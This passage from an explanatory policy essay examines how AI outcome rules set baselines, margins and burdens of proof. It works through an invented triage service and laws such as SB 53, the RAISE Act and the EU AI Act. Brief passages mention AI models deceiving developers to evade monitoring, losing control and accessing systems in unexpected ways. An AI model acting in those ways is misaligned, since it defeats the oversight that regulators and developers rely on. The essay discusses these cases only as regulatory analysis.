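4. State the margin as a number. With a baseline of 4 misses per 1,000, a margin of 25% and a margin of 1 per 1,000 are the same. If the baseline falls to 2, the percentage allows only half as many extra misses.
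5. Say who keeps the data, for how long and at whose expense. The Mercatus Center, an American think tank, advises agencies to evaluate measurement costs and plan compliance tests when they write a standard of this kind.
6. Say who bears the burden of proof, and so who loses if the evidence can't settle the comparison.
7. Say when the baseline changes and what replaces it.
8. Set the absolute ceiling.

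For the invented triage service, the clause could read:

> (1) A miss is an urgent case in which the patient stays at home after using the service. (2) The baseline is the miss rate of the district's nurse phone line in 2025, which was 4 per 1,000 urgent cases. The regulator adjusts it each year for the age and symptoms of callers. (3) In a calendar year, the service's miss rate must not exceed the baseline by more than 1 per 1,000. (4) Whatever the baseline, the service's miss rate must not exceed 6 per 1,000 in a calendar year. (5) The company pays an archive chosen by the regulator to keep the records of both services for ten years. (6) The regulator must prove a breach with 95% confidence. If the company loses or withholds records, it must instead prove compliance with 95% confidence. (7) Every three years, the regulator replaces the baseline with the average miss rate of other companies'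 comparable services, if that rate is lower.

Under paragraph 6, missing evidence counts against the company, as it does under the new European product liability rules. Paragraph 7 uses other companies' results to avoid the ratchet effect.

The new model misses 3 per 1,000, below the limit of 5, so it passes. Two changes to the clause would together make it fail, but neither would alone.

| Alternative | Limit per 1,000 | Regulator must prove a breach | Company must prove compliance |
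| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nurse line | 4 + 1 = 5 | Pass | Pass |
| Last year's model | 2 + 1 = 3 | Pass | Fail |

With last year's model as the alternative, the new model's miss rate is exactly at the limit. Even with 200,000 urgent cases for each model, chance could shift the measured difference in miss rates by about 0.3 per 1,000 in either direction. Neither side can prove its case, so whichever side has the burden of proof loses. A company that fails to get a lenient baseline can therefore still win by changing who bears that burden in paragraph 6.

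### California and New York

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must be of a listed kind, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. The law excludes risks from information that people can already get in substantially similar form "from a source other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose model such as those behind chatbots).

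This exclusion is close to a pre-AI baseline for information. The risk doesn't count if a chatbot repeats a passage from a published textbook, but it does count if the chatbot gives instructions that are otherwise available only from a rival's chatbot. A California State Assembly analysis lists the exclusion among the exemptions that amendments added to the bill.

The wording doesn't specify when the information must have been public, so the baseline changes as people publish more. It also doesn't specify how to treat a website that posts text written with a chatbot. If the website counts as the source, AI-written pages will gradually contaminate the baseline. Lawyers could also argue over "substantially similar form". Fifty scattered papers may contain every fact in a chatbot's step-by-step guide, but assembling those facts may be the hardest part of the work, so a court should not treat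 the papers and the guide as similar.

The exclusion affects only which risks the developer has to manage. SB 53 leaves developers to define their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities, so they can still write a comparison with rivals into those thresholds. A developer that makes a material change to its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days, so the public can at least see a change of baseline.

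New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2026), which contains the amended text, has the same exclusion and the same thresholds for deaths, injuries and damage. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The violations are failing to publish a required document, making false statements, failing to report an incident and failing to follow one's own framework, so causing a catastrophe is not itself a violation.

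The original act went further by prohibiting large developers from releasing a model that would create an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* adds that harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities, with its actions a "substantial factor". Those tests would have required a court to consider what would have happened without the developer. Under the amended act, a court deciding whether to fine a company can usually avoid that question because it only has to compare the company's conduct with its duties and promises.

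### A federal bill with two baselines

The *FRONTIER Act*, a U.S. House of Representatives bill dated July 2026, copies the exclusion for information from sources other than foundation models. But its definition of catastrophic risk covers help with weapons only if that help "is not publicly available", without specifying the source. If anyone can download an open model that gives the same help, a developer could argue that the help is publicly available and the risk doesn't count. The bill therefore has a pre-AI baseline in one paragraph and possibly a post-AI baseline in another. Repeating the words "from a source other than a foundation model" would fix the inconsistency.

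The bill also defines risk mitigation as acceptable if it ensures that a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't say what baseline to use for either. Suppose a model brings $10 billion of benefits compared with a world without AI, but only $0.5 billion compared with a world that has its rivals. Its expected catastrophic harm is $2 billion against the first baseline and $0.1 billion against the second. This model passes on either baseline. But a developer could make almost any model pass by measuring benefits against a world without AI and harm against a world that has the model's rivals, so the rule should require the same baseline for both.

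### The European Union and the White House accord

The EU AI Act compares a model with others to decide whether its developer has extra duties. A general-purpose model counts as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", which *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* describes as those of the most advanced models. *Article 51* presumes that a model has them if training it took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a tenth of the threshold in California and New York. The European Commission must update the thresholds when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

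This baseline moves with the industry. If the best models improve, an older model may no longer rank among the most advanced, even though its abilities haven't changed. A moving baseline is sensible for watching for new dangers, but the law also needs a fixed threshold to limit a known one. The operation count partly serves that purpose, since it stays the same until the Commission changes it. However, it measures computation rather than ability, and developers keep finding ways to get more ability from the same computation. The study proposes measuring ability directly by combining scores on many existing tests into a few general measures.

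None of this determines how much harm is acceptable. The Act's Code of Practice appears to allow some comparison with similar models, but only for some purposes.

American federal standards are even less specific. In September 2026, six companies signed a White House accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. The companies have since agreed to have "minimum internal standards" for their controls by 31 January 2027. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the controls should monitor models' alignment and prevent them from accessing digital or technical systems "in unexpected ways".

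The published commitments give no baseline, margin or ceiling. "Unexpected" implies a comparison with what someone expected, so before running a model, each company should at least write down which systems the model may use. Otherwise, a company can say after an incident that it had expected that kind of access. The companies must also hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, but Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

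### Who gains from the burden of proof

When nobody can establish the counterfactual with confidence, the burden of proof determines which mistakes the regulator makes. Suppose it judges 100 triage services against the nurse line's 4 misses per 1,000, with no margin. 80 of the services actually miss 3 per 1,000 and 20 miss 5, but the regulator doesn't know which are which. It has only one month of data, about 17,000 urgent cases from each service and from the nurse line. The standard error of each comparison (the typical error due to chance) is about 0.7 per 1,000.

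| Burden of proof | Safer services wrongly found in breach | Harmful services missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regulator must prove a breach with 95% confidence | 0 | 12 |
| The estimate decides, however uncertain | 6 | 2 |
| Company must prove compliance with 95% confidence | 47 | 0 |

Companies gain from the first rule, especially the 12 that escape. The third rule protects patients from harmful services but condemns more than half of the safer ones. It also favours large companies, because they can collect enough cases to prove they comply.

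The best rule depends on what happens after a finding of breach. Suppose the regulator closes the service and patients go back to the nurse line. A harmful service that stays open causes 200 more misses a year than the nurses would. Closing a safer one also causes 200 more, because the nurses miss cases it would have caught. The three rules then lead to about 2,400, 1,600 and 9,400 extra misses a year. Putting the burden on the company causes by far the most here, even though it sounds cautious. If 80 of the services were harmful and only 20 were safer, putting the burden on the regulator would cause the most.

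With a full year of data, the standard error falls to about 0.2 and all three rules produce almost no errors. Whoever bears the burden has a reason to collect that data, so there is a good argument for placing the burden on the party that can collect it most easily. That is the company for the model's own results and the hospital for the nurse line. A company shouldn't lose because a hospital failed to keep records.

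### What outcome rules have achieved

A rule based only on results is a form of performance-based regulation. Its main attraction is that companies can choose the cheapest way to reach the required result. A triage company might find that rewording one question prevents more misses than hiring ten doctors, which a regulator is unlikely to know.

These advantages are clearer in theory than in practice. In *Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese, Nash and Olmstead (2004) examine such rules in health, safety and environmental protection, and consider them one tool among several, effective only under certain conditions. In *The Limits of Performance-Based Regulation*, Coglianese (2017) warns regulators not to treat these rules as a panacea and advises them to compare the rules with the alternatives, including how they would enforce each one.

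*What Volkswagen Reveals about the Limits of Performance-Based Regulation* (Coglianese, 2015) discusses a case in which enforcement was the weak point. Volkswagen's diesel cars met American limits on nitrogen oxides in the laboratory because their software recognised the test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, some of the cars emitted up to 40 times the limit. The limit was a fixed number that required no counterfactual, yet Volkswagen still evaded it. The sample clause is harder to evade in this way because it counts misses among real patients rather than in a test.

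The scandal shows that a correct baseline is not enough if the company can influence how the regulator measures the outcome. One scandal doesn't prove that outcome rules work badly overall, since companies can also falsify the paperwork that other rules require.

### Where judging outcomes alone fails

Some harms are too rare for their rate to be measured. Suppose a rule allows each AI company a 0.1% chance a year of causing a catastrophe, and ten companies operate for five years without one. Those 50 company-years are still consistent with an annual risk of almost 6% per company, nearly 60 times the limit. To show with 95% confidence that the risk is below 0.1%, the ten companies would need about 300 years without a catastrophe, and their models would have to stay equally dangerous throughout. Without that evidence, the rule permits every model if the regulator must prove a breach and bans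 every model if the company must prove compliance.

A company may also be unable to pay for the harm it causes. Suppose one with assets of $10 billion has a 1% chance each year of causing a $100 billion disaster, and could halve that chance by spending $300 million a year. The spending would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year, so it is worthwhile for society. But the company can't lose more than its $10 billion, so the spending would save it only $50 million a year in expected payments, and it would choose not to spend the money even if the baseline were perfectly accurate.

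Regulators could require insurance, and an insurer liable for the full $100 billion would want the company to spend the money. But few insurers could cover a loss that large, and insurers would have as much trouble as the regulator estimating the risk.

Other harms appear too late. If a company discounts future costs at 10% a year, a $100 million payment due in 15 years counts for only about $24 million today, and the managers who made the decision may have left by then. Legal deadlines can also eliminate the payment. Under the new European product liability rules, most claims expire ten years after the product's release, or 25 years for injuries that are slow to appear. The counterfactual also becomes harder to establish over time because people forget and hospitals discard records.

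### Process duties and their weakness

The alternative is to require precautions before anyone is hurt. Coglianese and Lazer's *Management-Based Regulation* studies rules that make companies plan how to meet a public goal but let them choose the methods. In food safety, for example, a factory identifies where contamination could occur and plans how to control it, and an inspector checks the plan and the records. Coglianese and Lazer find that this approach can be effective when companies differ from one another and their results are hard to monitor. Both conditions hold for catastrophic risks from AI. An inspector also doesn't need to know what would have happened otherwise to check whether a company tested its model.

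The usual reply is that a company can follow every procedure and still cause harm. This is especially likely when the company writes the procedures itself. In New York, a developer that runs nine of the ten tests it promised has broken its own framework and risks a fine, even though another developer can comply by promising and running only one. The law therefore gives the more careful developer a reason to promise less. It requires frameworks to describe methods in detail, but a method described in detail need not be rigorous. The fine for a first violation is also small, at most 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to be covered.

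The *FRONTIER Act* would address part of this problem by having a federal official set minimum requirements for frameworks. It would also require that licensed private organisations assess the largest developers' safeguards. An organisation would lose its licence if models it had verified turned out to lack acceptable protection, unless it showed that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This adds some accountability for results to a rule about process, and it puts the burden of proof on the assessor. It is a good idea for faults that other tests can reveal, but it gives little help with a catastrophe that nobody can detect in advance.

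### When to combine them

Outcome rules suit harms that are frequent, quick to appear and small enough for the company to pay for. Harms that don't meet all three conditions need process duties. Many AI systems cause both kinds of harm, so they need both outcome rules and process duties.

| Harm from the triage service | Outcome rule | Process duty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary misses, about 600 a year | The sample clause | Keep the records |
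| A faulty update that tells every caller to stay at home | The sample clause, but only after the harm | Test updates on archived cases and keep the old version ready |
| Injuries that appear ten years later | Compensation from an insurer or a fund | Follow a sample of patients and preserve their records |

The faulty update shows why the sample clause is not enough on its own. The service handles about 550 urgent cases a day, so one day of telling everyone to stay at home could raise the year's miss rate from 3 to about 5.7 per 1,000. An hour of testing would probably have prevented that breach, which the regulator might not be able to prove until the year ended.

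A regulator can make rare disasters easier to measure by counting the events that come before them. If one loss of control in 100 leads to a death, a regulator that counts every loss of control has 100 times as many events to learn from as one that counts only deaths. California and New York count a loss of control as a reportable incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. The California State Assembly analysis lists that narrowing among the amendments to SB 53. Both states do count some cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, even if nobody is hurt. The *FRONTIER Act* would count every loss of control, which is the better rule for learning about risk. However, companies would have a reason to define "loss of control" narrowly.

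If a rule combines the two approaches, success under one should not be a defence under the other. The failed Rhode Island bill would have let a developer with good results escape liability for skipping its safety tests. The opposite mistake would be to let the triage company avoid paying for 1,200 misses because it had completed every test. Completing the tests may be a good reason to reduce a fine for carelessness, but it doesn't change how many patients the service missed.
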